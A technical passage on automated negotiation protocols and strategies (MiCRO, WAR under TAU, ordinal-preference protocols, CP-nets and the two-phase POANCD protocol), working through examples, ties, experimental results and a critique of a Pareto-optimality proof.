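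Even with the tie, the result depends on who starts. If the seller starts, the offers are u, p, t and q, and the seller accepts q because its next offer is worth no more than 60.

Even with ties, any agreement between two MiCRO agents is weakly Pareto-optimal. If both agents *strictly* preferred ω′ to the agreement, all three steps of the proof would still work, whatever ties the rankings contained elsewhere. The second step fails for q and r because the seller's next offer can be as good as r without the seller having gone past q.

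The seller had evidence that q was the better choice, because the buyer proposes outcomes from best to worst and proposed q before r. The seller could have answered r with q without losing any utility, and the buyer would have accepted. MiCRO has no step for reconsidering earlier offers, but a second phase would give the agents a chance to switch to q.

Exact ties are common in large negotiations with rounded scores. If an agent scores the 9,765,625 outcomes of the earlier ten-issue example from 0 to 1 to three decimal places, there are only 1,001 possible scores, so nearly 10,000 outcomes share each score on average. Most of these ties are harmless, because a tie matters only if it involves the agreement and the other agent isn't also indifferent between the tied outcomes.

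### When only one agent uses MiCRO, or the agents never agree

The proof also assumes that both agents work down their lists. In a variant of the example, the seller's utility for q stays at 61, so there are no ties, but the seller's target falls from 90 to 45 after its second offer. The buyer still uses MiCRO, and the offers are p, u, q, t and r as before. The seller rejects q while its target is 90, then accepts r once its target is 45. This agreement is dominated because the seller lowered its target in one large step.

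Two MiCRO agents can also fail to agree when a deal is available. Suppose the buyer's reservation value is 90 and the seller's is 5. The only outcome both would accept is p, worth 100 to the buyer and 10 to the seller. The buyer proposes p and has nothing else to offer, so it keeps repeating p. The seller proposes u and then t. It has now made two different offers and received one, so it stops conceding and repeats itself too. The seller would reach p only at the end of its list, so neither agent makes a new offer before the deadline.

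Mohammad therefore limits his strongest claim for MiCRO to balanced negotiations, in which the agents can reach an agreement by making almost the same number of concessions. He credits de Jonge with showing in 2024 that, in these negotiations, MiCRO guarantees Pareto-optimality, a form of fairness, and an agreement whenever one is possible. Elsewhere in the paper, Mohammad describes every MiCRO agreement as Pareto-optimal without mentioning ties, but the run that ended at r shows that this claim is too strong.

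According to *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations*, De Jonge also proved that MiCRO is theoretically optimal among the strategies he calls "consistent", under conditions that typically hold in the ANAC competitions. "Optimal" here refers to how well a strategy serves the agent that uses it, not to whether its agreements are Pareto-optimal.

MiCRO's competition results also concern the agent's own utility. It came 9th of 19 in ANAC 2022 and 2nd of 15 in 2023, against agents that often used machine learning or opponent models. A later analysis of the 2022 entries found that MiCRO formed the best empirical Nash equilibrium among them, an equilibrium calculated from the strategies' measured scores against each other. De Jonge concluded that if an agent can do this well without learning anything about its opponent, the usual ANAC negotiations may be too simple to compare sophisticated agents.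 He proposed MiCRO as a benchmark rather than for practical use.

### Three or more agents

With several opponents, an agent needs a new way to decide whether the others have conceded enough. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* considers counting the different offers each opponent has made and comparing m with the largest, average or smallest of these counts.

An agent that uses the largest number is easy to exploit. Suppose two agents use it and a third refuses to concede. The two keep responding to each other's new offers despite the third's refusal, so they may eventually offer a deal that is excellent for the third but bad for both of them. The average has a similar weakness. With the smallest number, an agent makes a new offer only if every opponent has made at least as many as it has, so a stubborn opponent gains nothing from the others' concessions.

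But using the smallest number can lead to deadlock. Suppose three agents take turns under the stacked protocol, where a proposal needs everyone's acceptance. Agents 1 and 3 have each made ten different offers, and agent 2 has made nine.

1. Agent 1 is ahead of agent 2, so it repeats an old offer.
2. Agent 2 is ready to make its tenth offer, but it prefers agent 1's old offer to anything new it would propose, so it accepts that instead.
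3. Agent 3 rejects the offer. It is also ahead of agent 2, so it repeats an old offer of its own.

Agent 2 has still made only nine offers, and the same thing can happen repeatedly. Counting the outcomes an agent accepts as well as those it proposes solves this problem. Agent 2's count then rises to ten when it accepts agent 1's offer, and the other two agents become willing to make new offers. The problem doesn't arise in two-agent negotiations, because the first acceptance ends them.

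The paper tests the corrected strategy on ten scenarios from ANAC 2015, against the winners from 2015, 2017 and 2018. MiCRO had the highest average utility, 0.814, followed by AgreeableAgent2018 with 0.805, PonPoko with 0.796 and Atlas3 with 0.758. The lead over AgreeableAgent2018 may be due to chance. MiCRO reached agreement in 92.6% of its sessions, compared with 99.0% for Atlas3, but its agreements gave it higher utility on average.

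Three MiCRO agents also formed an equilibrium, with an average utility of 0.837 per agent. An agent that switched to PonPoko against two MiCRO agents got 0.615. Three PonPoko agents formed an equilibrium too, but with a lower average of 0.746. The experiments measured utilities and agreement rates, not distance from the Pareto frontier, so they do not show how many of the three-agent deals were Pareto-optimal.

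### TAU and the WAR strategy

Under alternating offers, the buyer's offer of q lapses when the seller rejects it. Mohammad describes a protocol called TAU ("Tentative Agreements Unique Offers"), in which earlier offers still count. The agents may take turns or make offers at the same time. An outcome becomes the agreement only when every agent has both offered and accepted it. An agent that repeats an offer must keep repeating it for the rest of the negotiation, so it can't alternate between old offers while it waits for concessions.

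Mohammad pairs TAU with a strategy called WAR, for "Wasting Accepting Rational". A WAR agent first offers every outcome that is worse for it than no deal, in random order. It then offers the remaining outcomes from best to worst, breaking ties at random, and finally repeats its last offer. It accepts any outcome that is at least as good for it as no deal. The early offers are harmless because TAU requires both agents to accept an outcome, and the agent would refuse these itself. Like MiCRO, WAR requires an agent to know only its own ranking of the outcomes, including no deal.

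Without ties, the proof of Pareto-optimality is shorter than for MiCRO. If both agents preferred ω′ to the agreement ω, each would have offered ω′ before ω. Each would also have accepted ω′, because ω was already acceptable and ω′ is better, so they would have agreed on ω′ first.

The early, wasted offers affect how the agents share the gains. Each agent's list contains every outcome, so both lists have the same length, and an agent with few acceptable outcomes reaches its favourite late. If k of an agent's acceptable outcomes are worse for it than ω, it offers ω exactly k places before the end of its list. Two WAR agents therefore agree on an outcome for which the smaller of their two values of k is as large as possible. With the seller's utility for q at 61 and reservation values of 0, k is 4 for the buyer and 3 for the seller at q, and the smaller k is below 3 at every other outcome. This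 rule resembles the Kalai solution, a fairness standard that equalises the parties' gains over no deal, but it is based on places in a ranking instead of utilities.

WAR also finds the deal that the two MiCRO agents missed. When the reservation values are 90 and 5, the buyer first offers the five outcomes it would refuse, then offers p sixth. The seller also offers p sixth, because p is last on its list, and both accept it.

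The tie between q and r can lead to a dominated deal here too. With the original utilities, the buyer offers p, q and r in that order. The seller offers u and t, then chooses at random between q and r, which are both worth 60 to it. If it picks q, they agree on q because both have offered it. If it picks r, they agree on r, which q dominates, so the chance of a dominated deal is 50%.

Mohammad's result excludes this case. It covers negotiations between two agents in which no outcome gives one agent the same utility as the final agreement but gives the other a different utility. If the agreement is r, then q violates this condition, because both outcomes are worth 60 to the seller, but q is worth 80 to the buyer and r only 60. A tie for both agents would be harmless, because neither would care which of the two outcomes they chose.

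Within these limits, Mohammad states that two WAR agents always agree when an acceptable deal exists, that the agreement is Pareto-optimal, and that the strategies form a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, neither agent can gain by deviating, given its beliefs about the other's preferences, which it updates during the negotiation. But the documentation for *WARNegotiator*, an implementation in the automated negotiation platform NegMAS, describes the strategy as "an equilibrium but not complete", where a complete strategy would always find an agreement when one exists. Under the rules in Mohammad's paper, two WAR agents with enough turns must find one, because each eventually offers every outcome. With a short deadline, they may run out of time while making their wasted offers.

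Mohammad reports that TAU with WAR is faster and fairer in practice than leading strategies for alternating offers. The only disadvantage he names is that the agents reveal more about their preferences. They do so because an agent's sequence of real offers is the top part of its private ranking.

### Equilibrium agreements when preferences are known

Agents that know each other's preferences can work out in advance which agreement to expect. In Rubinstein's model of dividing a pie, suppose that delay multiplies player 1's share by δ₁ per round and player 2's by δ₂. Let x be the share player 1 gets when it makes the offer. Player 1 would then accept δ₁x from player 2 now, since it could get x one round later. That leaves 1 − δ₁x for player 2, so player 2 would accept δ₂(1 − δ₁x) from player 1 now. In equilibrium, player 1 offers exactly that much, which gives:

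x = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

If both discount factors are 0.9, player 1 gets about 53% of the pie. Player 2 accepts the first offer, so neither loses anything to delay. But each player must know the other's discount factor to calculate the offer. With several issues, an agent also needs to know how much weight the other gives each issue to find trades, as in the package deals studied by Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings.

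The monotonic concession protocol, associated with Rosenschein and Zlotkin, uses knowledge of preferences more directly. Both agents propose a deal at the same time. They agree if either agent's proposal gives the other at least as much utility as the other's own proposal. Otherwise, each agent either repeats its proposal or concedes by making one that is better for the other agent. The negotiation fails if neither concedes. An agent has to know the other's utilities to tell whether its own new proposal is a concession.

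The Zeuthen strategy, named after the economist Frederik Zeuthen, determines who concedes. Each agent compares what it would lose by accepting the other's proposal with what it would lose if talks failed. With reservation values of 0, agent i's willingness to risk failure is

[uᵢ(own proposal) − uᵢ(other's proposal)] / uᵢ(own proposal)

The agent with the lower number concedes. Suppose the buyer has proposed q and the seller t. The buyer's number is (80 − 30)/80, or 0.625, and the seller's is (90 − 60)/90, or 0.33, so the seller concedes. The seller's best remaining proposals are q and r, and either one leads to agreement on q, because the buyer's proposal of q already gives the seller 60. In general, the agent whose proposal has the lower product of utilities concedes, which moves the agents towards the Nash solution. The Nash solution is Pareto-optimal even when there are ties, as long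 as it gives both agents more than no deal.

### Rankings and offers that agents can make only once

Agents may know each other's rankings of the outcomes without knowing any utilities. *Negotiation Strategies for Agents with Ordinal Preferences* (Erlich, Hazon and Kraus, 2018) analyses a protocol for this case that Nejat Anbarci introduced in 1993. Two agents alternate offers, and neither may repeat its own or the other's offers. If only one outcome is left, it becomes the agreement. The analysis assumes that neither ranking has ties and that both agents prefer any agreement to none.

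Each agent can therefore reject only a limited number of offers. If there are six outcomes and the buyer makes the first offer, the seller can reject the first, third and fifth offers, so it can always avoid its three worst outcomes. The buyer can reject the second and fourth offers but not the sixth, which is the last outcome left, so it can avoid its two worst. When the seller's utility for q is 61, the seller can avoid r, s and p, and the buyer can avoid t and u, which leaves only q.

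Anbarci showed that when rational agents have full information, this protocol has only one equilibrium outcome, which is Pareto-optimal. Erlich and colleagues give a simple way to reach it. If there is an outcome that both agents can rule out, the agent whose turn it is proposes it. Otherwise, it proposes the remaining outcome that the other agent likes least. The other agent works out which outcome they would reach if both continued this way, and rejects any offer it likes less. An agent can calculate its move in time proportional to the number of outcomes, while the earlier method took time at least proportional to the square of that number.

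In the example, the agents propose p, u, s, t and r in turn and reject all five, which leaves q. These agents use most of their offers to remove outcomes that the other agent would refuse anyway, whereas MiCRO agents start with offers they like.

The ban on ties matters here too, because a seller that valued q and r equally would lose nothing by accepting the fifth offer, r, instead of waiting for q.

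Erlich and colleagues also relate the equilibrium to a rule called Rational Compromise. The rule compares the two agents' favourite outcomes, then their top two, then their top three, and stops as soon as the lists overlap. In the example, the top-three lists are p, q, r and u, t, q, so the rule selects q. The rule can select one or two outcomes, and the equilibrium outcome is always among them. Two MiCRO agents search through their offers in much the same way, without seeing each other's lists.

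In *Negotiation strategies for agents with ordinal preferences*, Hazon, Erlich and colleagues (2024) tested the protocol with 150 people in ten negotiations. The participants tended to reach the equilibrium outcome, although they often departed from the equilibrium strategy. An automated agent that followed the strategy did significantly better than the human negotiators. Earlier studies, by contrast, had often found that equilibrium strategies did badly against people.

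### The same protocol with private rankings

This equilibrium no longer exists when the agents don't know each other's rankings. Ideally, each agent's strategy would depend only on its own ranking and be a best reply whatever the other's ranking was. Hazon and colleagues prove that no pair of strategies achieves this at every point in the negotiation. In their counterexample, one agent gets an outcome it prefers by acting as if it had a different ranking. The 2018 version of the theorem was stated for a wider class of equilibria, but its proof establishes only the narrower 2024 version.

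Erlich and colleagues therefore turn to a strategy that protects an agent against the worst case. The agent works out how many offers it can still reject and sets aside that many outcomes from the bottom of its ranking. It can offer any of the remaining outcomes, and it accepts only those. This guarantees the agent an outcome from the upper part of its original ranking, whatever the other agent does.

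Two agents that both play it safe can still reach a dominated agreement, even without ties. Suppose the seller opens and its utility for q is still 61. The seller can reject two offers, so its upper part consists of u, t, q and r. The buyer can reject three, so its upper part consists of p, q and r. The seller may open with r, and the buyer will accept it, although both agents prefer q to r.

Erlich and colleagues suggest that an agent offer the *best* outcome in its upper part each time. The offers are then u, p, t and q, and the seller accepts q. Two MiCRO agents make the same four offers when the seller opens. The improvement comes from the order of the offers, since neither agent has learned the other's ranking in advance.

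It is also enough for one agent to know the other's ranking, provided the other uses the cautious strategy. The informed agent can then get its favourite among the outcomes in the upper part of the other's ranking. If there are no ties, this agreement is Pareto-optimal, because any outcome both agents preferred to it would also lie in that upper part, and the informed agent would have chosen it instead.

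All these methods require an agent to rank every outcome, either to make its offers in order or to work out which outcomes it can rule out. An agent can't do this if it finds some pairs of outcomes incomparable, and even if it can compare every pair, there may be too many outcomes to sort. If the issues are interdependent, the agent can't find its next-best outcome just by lowering its demand on the issue it cares about least.

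## A protocol with an initial-agreement phase and an improvement phase

A negotiation over 100 issues with two values each has 2¹⁰⁰ possible outcomes, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A computer that read a billion of them per second would need about 40 trillion years to read them all, so an agent can't begin by listing every outcome from best to worst, as MiCRO and WAR require.

In 2011, Li and colleagues presented a protocol for negotiations of this size called POANCD ("Protocol to reach Optimal agreement in Negotiation over Combinatorial Domains"). A combinatorial domain is a set of outcomes that each combine values for several issues.

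In the first phase, two agents propose partial deals, which fix only some of the issues, and work out the details only where both have shown interest. This phase ends with one or two initial agreements. In the second phase, each agent discloses some other outcomes it does not object to, and the other agent may choose one of them instead.

### Earlier protocols

The idea of a second phase predates POANCD. Lang and Brunn (2005), in *Pareto-Efficiency without Giving-In*, proposed a two-phase protocol for negotiations over several issues, or attributes. Lai, Sycara and Li (2007), in *A Pareto Optimal Model for Automated Multi-attribute Negotiations*, presented a model that achieves Pareto-optimality in the limit.

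A closer predecessor is the protocol that Sabyasachi Saha and Sandip Sen presented in *Negotiating efficient outcomes over multiple issues* (2006). It is designed for two agents that don't know each other's preferences and have no mediator they both trust. If the agents are rational and have the same ordinal preferences, the protocol guarantees an agreement that is Pareto-optimal and envy-free, meaning that neither agent would prefer the other's share. If their ordinal preferences differ, it leads rational agents to an envy-free agreement that is near-optimal.

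A year later, *An Efficient Protocol for Negotiation over Multiple Indivisible Resources* (Saha and Sen, 2007) addressed goods that the agents cannot split. Two agents can divide ten such goods in 1,024 ways. The protocol lets them find efficient allocations by systematically searching only some of the possibilities. POANCD has the same aim and also searches only some of the outcomes, but it covers issues of any kind, including interdependent ones. Li and colleagues point out that some procedures for dividing goods produce optimal agreements only if two goods together are worth the sum of their separate values.

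*On Efficient Mediation Approach to Multi-issue Negotiation with Optimal and Fair Outcomes* (Li, 2010) describes MNCP, a mediated approach for finding Pareto-optimal agreements that leave the worse-off agent as well off as possible. POANCD, on which Li is also first author, has no such fairness goal, and Li and colleagues leave fairness to future work.

### CP-nets

No user could rank 2¹⁰⁰ outcomes for an agent. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011) observe in *CP-nets* that many users lack the patience, and sometimes the ability, to give detailed rankings or utility functions. A conditional preference network (CP-net), a representation that dates from 1999, builds an agent's preferences from much simpler statements. Cai, Zhan and Jiang, in *Completion of User Preference based on CP-nets in Automated Negotiation*, count CP-nets among the most important ways to represent a user's preferences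 in this field.

For each issue, the user names its parents, which are the other issues that affect which value is best. The user then ranks the issue's values once for every combination of the parents' values. Each ranking holds only if all else is equal, so by itself it compares only outcomes that agree on every other issue. A CP-net for 100 two-valued issues with at most five parents each requires at most 100 × 2⁵ = 3,200 rankings of two values each.

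Boutilier and colleagues give the example of a diner who prefers fish soup to vegetable soup. With fish soup the diner prefers white wine, and with vegetable soup red. These statements are enough to rank all four dinners:

1. fish soup with white wine
2. fish soup with red wine
3. vegetable soup with red wine
4. vegetable soup with white wine

The second dinner ranks higher than the third, even though the third has the right wine for its soup and the second does not. This is because a preference about a parent issue always outweighs a preference about a single issue that depends on it.

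A CP-net can also leave some outcomes unranked against each other. Suppose the diner must choose a main course too, prefers meat to fish, and wants fish soup before meat but vegetable soup before fish. Meat with vegetable soup and white wine has the better main course, but the wrong soup for it and the wrong wine for that soup. Fish with vegetable soup and red wine has the worse main course, but the right soup and wine to go with it. The two dinners are incomparable because the network does not specify whether one failure on the main course is worse than two lesser failures.

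An agent with a CP-net can find the best way to complete a partial deal by going through the network from parents to children. It gives each unsettled issue the value it prefers given the values of that issue's parents. If vegetable soup is already fixed, for example, the diner adds meat and red wine. This takes time proportional to the number of issues if the network is acyclic, meaning that no issue depends on itself through a chain of parents.

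Comparing two given outcomes can be much harder. To prove that one is better, the agent must find a path from the worse outcome to the better one that changes one issue at a time and improves the outcome at every step. *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009) describes this problem as NP-hard even for acyclic networks. Some special cases are easy, but no known method is fast in every case.

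POANCD uses these two operations, completing a partial deal and comparing two outcomes, and is designed to keep the number of comparisons small. Agents can take part without CP-nets. For example, an agent with a weighted-sum utility function completes a partial deal by choosing its highest-scoring value for each remaining issue.

### The negotiation tree

The agents arrange partial deals in a negotiation tree. Its root is the empty deal, in which no issue has a value yet. Each level below fixes the value of one more issue, and the nodes at the deepest level are complete outcomes. The agents build only the parts of the tree they need, so a leaf, meaning a node without children, can be either a partial deal or a complete outcome.

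In the laptop negotiation, suppose delivery comes first and warranty second. The root then has two children, "one week" and "six weeks", and the agents may later add two warranty lengths below either.

Each agent judges a node by its best possible agreement (BPA), the outcome that agent prefers among those that complete the partial deal. The same node usually has a different BPA for each agent. At "six weeks", the buyer's BPA has a three-year warranty and is worth 0.2 to the buyer, while the seller's has a one-year warranty and is worth 1 to the seller. A BPA is an optimistic estimate, because the other agent may never agree to its values for the remaining issues.

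Each agent also keeps a private list, called its fringe, of the leaves it has not yet proposed. The node with the best BPA comes first, and nodes with incomparable BPAs can go in either order. An agent with several equally good BPAs at one node can put all of them into its fringe.

### First phase

The first phase proceeds as follows:

1. A random device chooses the order of the issues. The root gets one child for each value of the first issue, and each agent puts these nodes into its fringe.
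2. In every round, each agent takes the first node from its fringe and proposes it. Neither agent sees the other's proposal.
3. A leaf becomes *open* once both agents have proposed it, in the same round or in different ones.
4. If no open leaf is a complete outcome, each one gets a child for every value of the next issue. Both agents insert these children into their fringes and return to step 2.
5. If an open leaf is a complete outcome, it becomes an initial agreement and the agents stop proposing.

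Each of the two proposals in a round can open only one leaf, so at most two leaves can open per round. If both are complete outcomes, there are two initial agreements. If one is complete and the other is still a partial deal, a special rule applies.

One agent, X, proposed the complete outcome ω in an earlier round, and the other, Y, has just proposed it too. In the same round, X has proposed a partial deal that Y had proposed before. Y may therefore prefer something within the partial deal to ω, but X has no reason to concede further now that it has ω. The rule requires X to disclose its own BPA within the partial deal. Y may then add that outcome to the initial agreements, unless it prefers ω. The formula for this step in Li and colleagues' paper uses Y's index, but their worked example shows that X discloses its own BPA.

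The protocol requires only that an agent propose a leaf it has not proposed before. Proposing the node with the best BPA is a strategy that the agent may choose. Li and colleagues reason that a rational agent will always choose the best option still on its list, and their argument for Pareto-optimality assumes that both agents do so.

The laptop negotiation takes four rounds:

| Round | Buyer proposes | Seller proposes | Opened |
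|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one week | six weeks | none |
| 2 | six weeks | one week | both partial deals |
| 3 | one week, three years | six weeks, one year | none |
| 4 | one week, one year | one week, one year | this outcome |

The agreement is worth 0.8 to each agent. When the same two agents settled delivery first and then the warranty, they could end with a deal worth only 0.2 to each. The negotiation tree also takes the issues in order, but opening the "six weeks" branch does not commit the agents to it, so the seller can still give up the late delivery in exchange for the short warranty.

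If both agents follow the rules, the first phase always ends with an agreement. The agents have made equally many proposals, so the number of leaves that only the buyer has proposed equals the number that only the seller has proposed. An agent could run out of nodes only if it had already proposed every leaf. There would then be no leaf that only the other agent had proposed, so both agents must have proposed every leaf, and the leaves would already have opened.

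The drawback of this certainty is that the agents can arrive at a deal that one of them would refuse, because POANCD has no move for leaving and ignores reservation values. Adding such a move takes some care, because an agent whose fringe contains only unacceptable outcomes may still get a good deal if the other agent later opens a node that it proposed earlier.

### How POANCD differs from taking turns

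In POANCD, the agents don't take turns. Both propose in the same round without seeing each other's choices, and a proposal counts for the rest of the phase. They agree when their proposals coincide, with no separate move for accepting, so POANCD is related to strict turn-taking but in this respect closer to TAU.

Some turn-based protocols also gather several proposals before the agents decide. Aydoğan and colleagues describe the Alternating Multiple Offers Protocol, in which all agents make bids and then vote on them. It has no walk-away move either. But its agents bid and vote to reach an initial agreement, whereas POANCD's second phase starts from an agreement the agents already have.

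### Second phase

The improvement phase uses the nodes left in the two fringes. For each initial agreement ω, the agents do the following:

1. Each agent compares ω with its BPA at every node left in its fringe. It discloses the BPAs that it finds exactly as good as ω or incomparable with it.
2. The other agent looks through the disclosed outcomes and picks the one it likes best, or it keeps ω. It picks an outcome only if it does not like ω better.
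3. If either agent has picked an outcome, the picked outcomes replace ω. If neither has, ω stays.

Both agents disclose and both may pick, so two outcomes can replace a single initial agreement. If more than one outcome remains after the agents have dealt with every initial agreement, the final agreement is chosen from them at random.

Each agent discloses only outcomes it finds equal or incomparable to ω, so neither would disclose an outcome ω′ that both strictly prefer. The first phase therefore has to ensure that no such ω′ exists, which means that every initial agreement must be weakly Pareto-optimal. Li and colleagues offer a proof that it does. The second phase then has to deal only with improvements that help one agent and leave the other indifferent or unable to compare.

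An agent that is indifferent between two outcomes loses nothing by switching. This is less clear when the agent cannot compare them. Li and colleagues define a rational agent as one that will accept any replacement it does not like less than ω, including ones it cannot compare with ω.

Boutilier and colleagues, however, treat two outcomes as incomparable when the network contains too little information to rank them. The diner may prefer one of the two dinners with vegetable soup even though the network doesn't rank them. If the initial agreement is the one with fish and red wine, the diner's agent may disclose the one with meat and white wine, and the diner could end up with a dinner they like less. The definition of Pareto-optimality for incomparable outcomes would still count the change as an improvement if the other agent gained.

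### A single issue with six values

The six outcomes p to u can serve as the values of a single issue. The root then has six children, each a complete outcome and its own BPA. The utilities are unchanged, so the seller still values q and r equally.

| Round | Buyer proposes | Seller proposes | Opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p | u | none |
| 2 | q | t | none |
| 3 | r | r | r |

In the third round, the seller proposes r, but it could equally well have proposed q. The buyer has now proposed r too, so r is the initial agreement, although q is a Pareto improvement on it.

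The buyer's fringe still contains s, t and u. The buyer values them at 55, 30 and 10, compared with 60 for r, so it discloses none of them. The seller's fringe contains q, s and p. The seller discloses q, which it values as much as r. The buyer would get 80 from q instead of 60, so it picks q, which replaces r as the final agreement.

If the seller had proposed q in the third round, q would have opened at once, because the buyer had already proposed it in the second round. The seller would then have disclosed r in the improvement phase, and the buyer would have kept q. POANCD therefore leads to q whichever way the seller breaks the tie. Two MiCRO agents ended at r when the buyer started, and two WAR agents had a 50% chance of doing so.

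Reservation values also matter here. If the buyer could get 90 elsewhere, only p would be acceptable to it, but the agents would still make the same proposals and reach q, which is worth 80 to the buyer. Two WAR agents would agree on p if it were also acceptable to the seller.

POANCD saves effort only when there are several issues, because the agents can then leave whole branches of the tree unexplored. With a single issue, the tree has only one level, so all the outcomes are there from the start. If that issue has n values, the agents may need up to n/2 + 1 rounds, rounded down if n is odd, before their proposals coincide.

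### Three issues over five rounds

Li and colleagues give an example with three issues, A, B and C, each with two possible values. Here, 1 and 0 stand for the two values, and a dot marks an issue without a value. The outcome 101 has A = 1, B = 0 and C = 1, while 10· is the partial deal that fixes only A = 1 and B = 0.

Both agents have CP-nets. Agent 1 ranks 111 first, then 101, then 001, with the other five outcomes below these. Agent 2 ranks all eight outcomes in the order 100, 000, 001, 101, 111, 011, 010, 110. The random order of the issues is A, B, C, so the root's children are 1·· and 0··. The brackets in the following table give the proposing agent's BPA.

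| Round | Agent 1 proposes | Agent 2 proposes | Opened | New nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1·· (111) | 1·· (100) | 1·· | 11·, 10· |
| 2 | 11· (111) | 10· (100) | none | none |
| 3 | 10· (101) | 0·· (000) | 10· | 101, 100 |
| 4 | 101 | 100 | none | none |
| 5 | 0·· (001) | 101 | 101, 0·· | none |

In round 1, both agents propose A = 1, but agent 1 is aiming for 111 and agent 2 for 100. They disagree about B in round 2. In round 3, agent 1 proposes 10·, which agent 2 had already proposed, so this node opens and the agents can consider C.

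Agent 2's proposals do not go steadily from better to worse. In round 3, it proposes 0··, which can at best lead to 000, its second choice. Because 10· opens in the same round, agent 2's favourite, 100, then becomes available as a complete outcome, and agent 2 proposes it in round 4.

In round 5, agent 2 proposes 101, which agent 1 had proposed in round 4, so 101 is an initial agreement. But agent 1 has also just proposed 0··, which agent 2 had proposed in round 3, so the special rule applies. Agent 1 discloses 001, its BPA within 0··. Agent 2 prefers 001 to 101 and adds it to the initial agreements.

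In the second phase, Agent 1's fringe contains only 100, which it likes less than either initial agreement. Agent 2's fringe contains only 11·, where its BPA is 111, and it also likes 111 less than either initial agreement. Neither agent has anything to disclose, so a random draw decides between the initial agreements, 101 and 001.

Outcomes 101 and 001 are both Pareto-optimal. Agent 1 prefers only 111 to 101, and agent 2 likes 111 less than 101. Agent 1 prefers only 111 and 101 to 001, and agent 2 ranks both below 001. Each agent has found BPAs at six nodes, but these include only four of the eight possible outcomes.

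Moving from 101 to 001 is not a Pareto improvement, because it makes agent 1 worse off. For fairness, the special rule gives agent 2 an even chance of getting the deal it prefers, so agent 1 gains nothing by disclosing 001.

The rule would be unnecessary if the agents took turns, since only one node could open at a time, but the result would then depend on who started. With the same preferences and the same way of choosing nodes, taking turns leads to 001 if agent 1 starts and to 101 if agent 2 starts. Each agent would do worse by going first. Simultaneous proposals and the random draw remove this effect.

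### Experiments on the effort required

Li and colleagues tested how much work POANCD requires, using pairs of agents with randomly generated CP-nets. They ran 1,000 negotiations for each number of two-valued issues and 500 for each number of issues with up to five values. The networks were of a simple type, with at most one directed path from any issue to another, and no issue had more than five parents. The agents used a heuristic method developed by the same researchers to compare outcomes.

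The following table gives averages. Outcomes considered and comparisons are counts per agent, and the rounds are those of the first phase.

| Issues | Possible outcomes | Outcomes considered | Comparisons | Rounds | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, two-valued | 4 | 2.80 | 5.36 | 3.38 | 0.10 |
| 10, two-valued | 1,024 | 15.84 | 45.05 | 17.70 | 0.30 |
| 20, two-valued | 1,048,576 | 31.19 | 86.03 | 34.31 | 1.06 |
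| 50, two-valued | 2⁵⁰ | 77.67 | 207.42 | 84.28 | 6.60 |
| 100, two-valued | 2¹⁰⁰ | 155.14 | 410.62 | 168.09 | 30.03 |
| 2, multi-valued | up to 25 | 2.81 | 17.24 | 4.17 | 0.05 |
| 5, multi-valued | up to 3,125 | 8.56 | 70.18 | 12.21 | 0.78 |
| 10, multi-valued | up to 9,765,625 | 16.06 | 125.69 | 22.86 | 9.81 |
| 15, multi-valued | up to 5¹⁵ | 22.71 | 169.99 | 32.75 | 151.20 |
| 25, multi-valued | up to 5²⁵ | 37.75 | 266.62 | 53.06 | 301.05 |

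The number of outcomes an agent considers grows with the number of issues, not with the number of possible outcomes. With ten or more issues, an agent considers close to 1.5 or 1.6 outcomes per issue, whether the issues have two values or up to five. With 100 two-valued issues, each agent considered about 155 of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible outcomes and made about 411 comparisons over 168 rounds.

The running time rises faster than the number of comparisons. Doubling the number of two-valued issues from 50 to 100 doubled the comparisons but multiplied the running time by 4.5. The running time divided by the number of comparisons each agent made was about 0.007 seconds for ten two-valued issues, 0.07 seconds for 100, and more than a second for 25 multi-valued issues. Li and colleagues note that comparing outcomes is much more complex when issues have more than two values. Negotiations over 25 such issues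 took 301 seconds on average, which would have exceeded the three-minute deadline in ANAC 2015, although a current computer would be faster than the one they used in 2011.

These figures may not carry over to other preferences. Li and colleagues drew the two agents' networks at random, whereas a real buyer and seller often want opposite things on most issues. They claim a large saving over exhaustive search only for most negotiations. They describe the extension to three or more agents as a minor modification, but their experiments cover only two.

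The experiments measured effort but did not check whether the agreements were Pareto-optimal. A direct check was feasible for the smaller negotiations. With ten two-valued issues, it would have meant comparing the final agreement with the 1,023 other outcomes from each agent's point of view. The results also omit how often the second phase replaced an initial agreement, so they do not show how much that phase contributed.

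## Whether the proof of Pareto-optimality holds

Li and colleagues' proof that POANCD guarantees Pareto-optimal agreements works for a single issue, apart from a gap in the final random draw. It fails for two or more issues, where the agents can end with an outcome even though both prefer another one.

### The two steps of the proof

The proof first tries to establish that every initial agreement is weakly Pareto-optimal. It runs as follows:

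1. Suppose that ω is an initial agreement but both agents prefer ω′.
2. Some leaf of the negotiation tree contains ω′. The leaf is either ω′ itself or a partial deal that ω′ completes.
3. Each agent's BPA at that leaf is at least as good for it as ω′, and therefore better than ω.
4. Each agent proposes the node with the best BPA first, so both proposed this leaf, or nodes below it, before they proposed ω.
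5. Then ω cannot have become an agreement, which contradicts the assumption.

The rest of the proof concerns the second phase. If ω is weakly Pareto-optimal but still dominated, the outcome that dominates it must leave one agent indifferent between the two or unable to compare them. That agent discloses such outcomes, and the other agent picks the one it likes best. Li and colleagues conclude that the result is Pareto-optimal.

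Each part of the proof has an unstated premise. Line 4 assumes that the leaf containing ω′ already existed when each agent proposed ω. The argument about the second phase assumes that the agents disclose the outcome that dominates ω, although they disclose only BPAs, and only at nodes they have not yet proposed.

### One issue

With one issue, every outcome is a leaf from the first round, so line 4 causes no problem. If both agents preferred ω′ to ω, each would have proposed ω′ in an earlier round than ω, so the first phase would have ended with both having proposed ω′ before both had proposed ω. The same best-to-worst argument works for alternating offers, and it allows for ties elsewhere in the rankings.

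Now suppose that ω′ is better than ω for the buyer and equally good for the seller. The buyer proposed ω′ before ω. The seller can't have proposed ω′ before the last round, because ω′ would then have been agreed earlier. In most cases, the seller has not proposed ω′ at all, so ω′ is still in the seller's fringe. The seller then discloses it, and the buyer picks ω′ or an offer it likes at least as much.

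The remaining possibility is that the seller proposed ω′ in the last round. For example, in a negotiation with only two outcomes, a and b, the buyer might prefer b while the seller is indifferent but happens to propose a before b.

| Round | Buyer proposes | Seller proposes | Opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | none |
| 2 | a | b | a, b |

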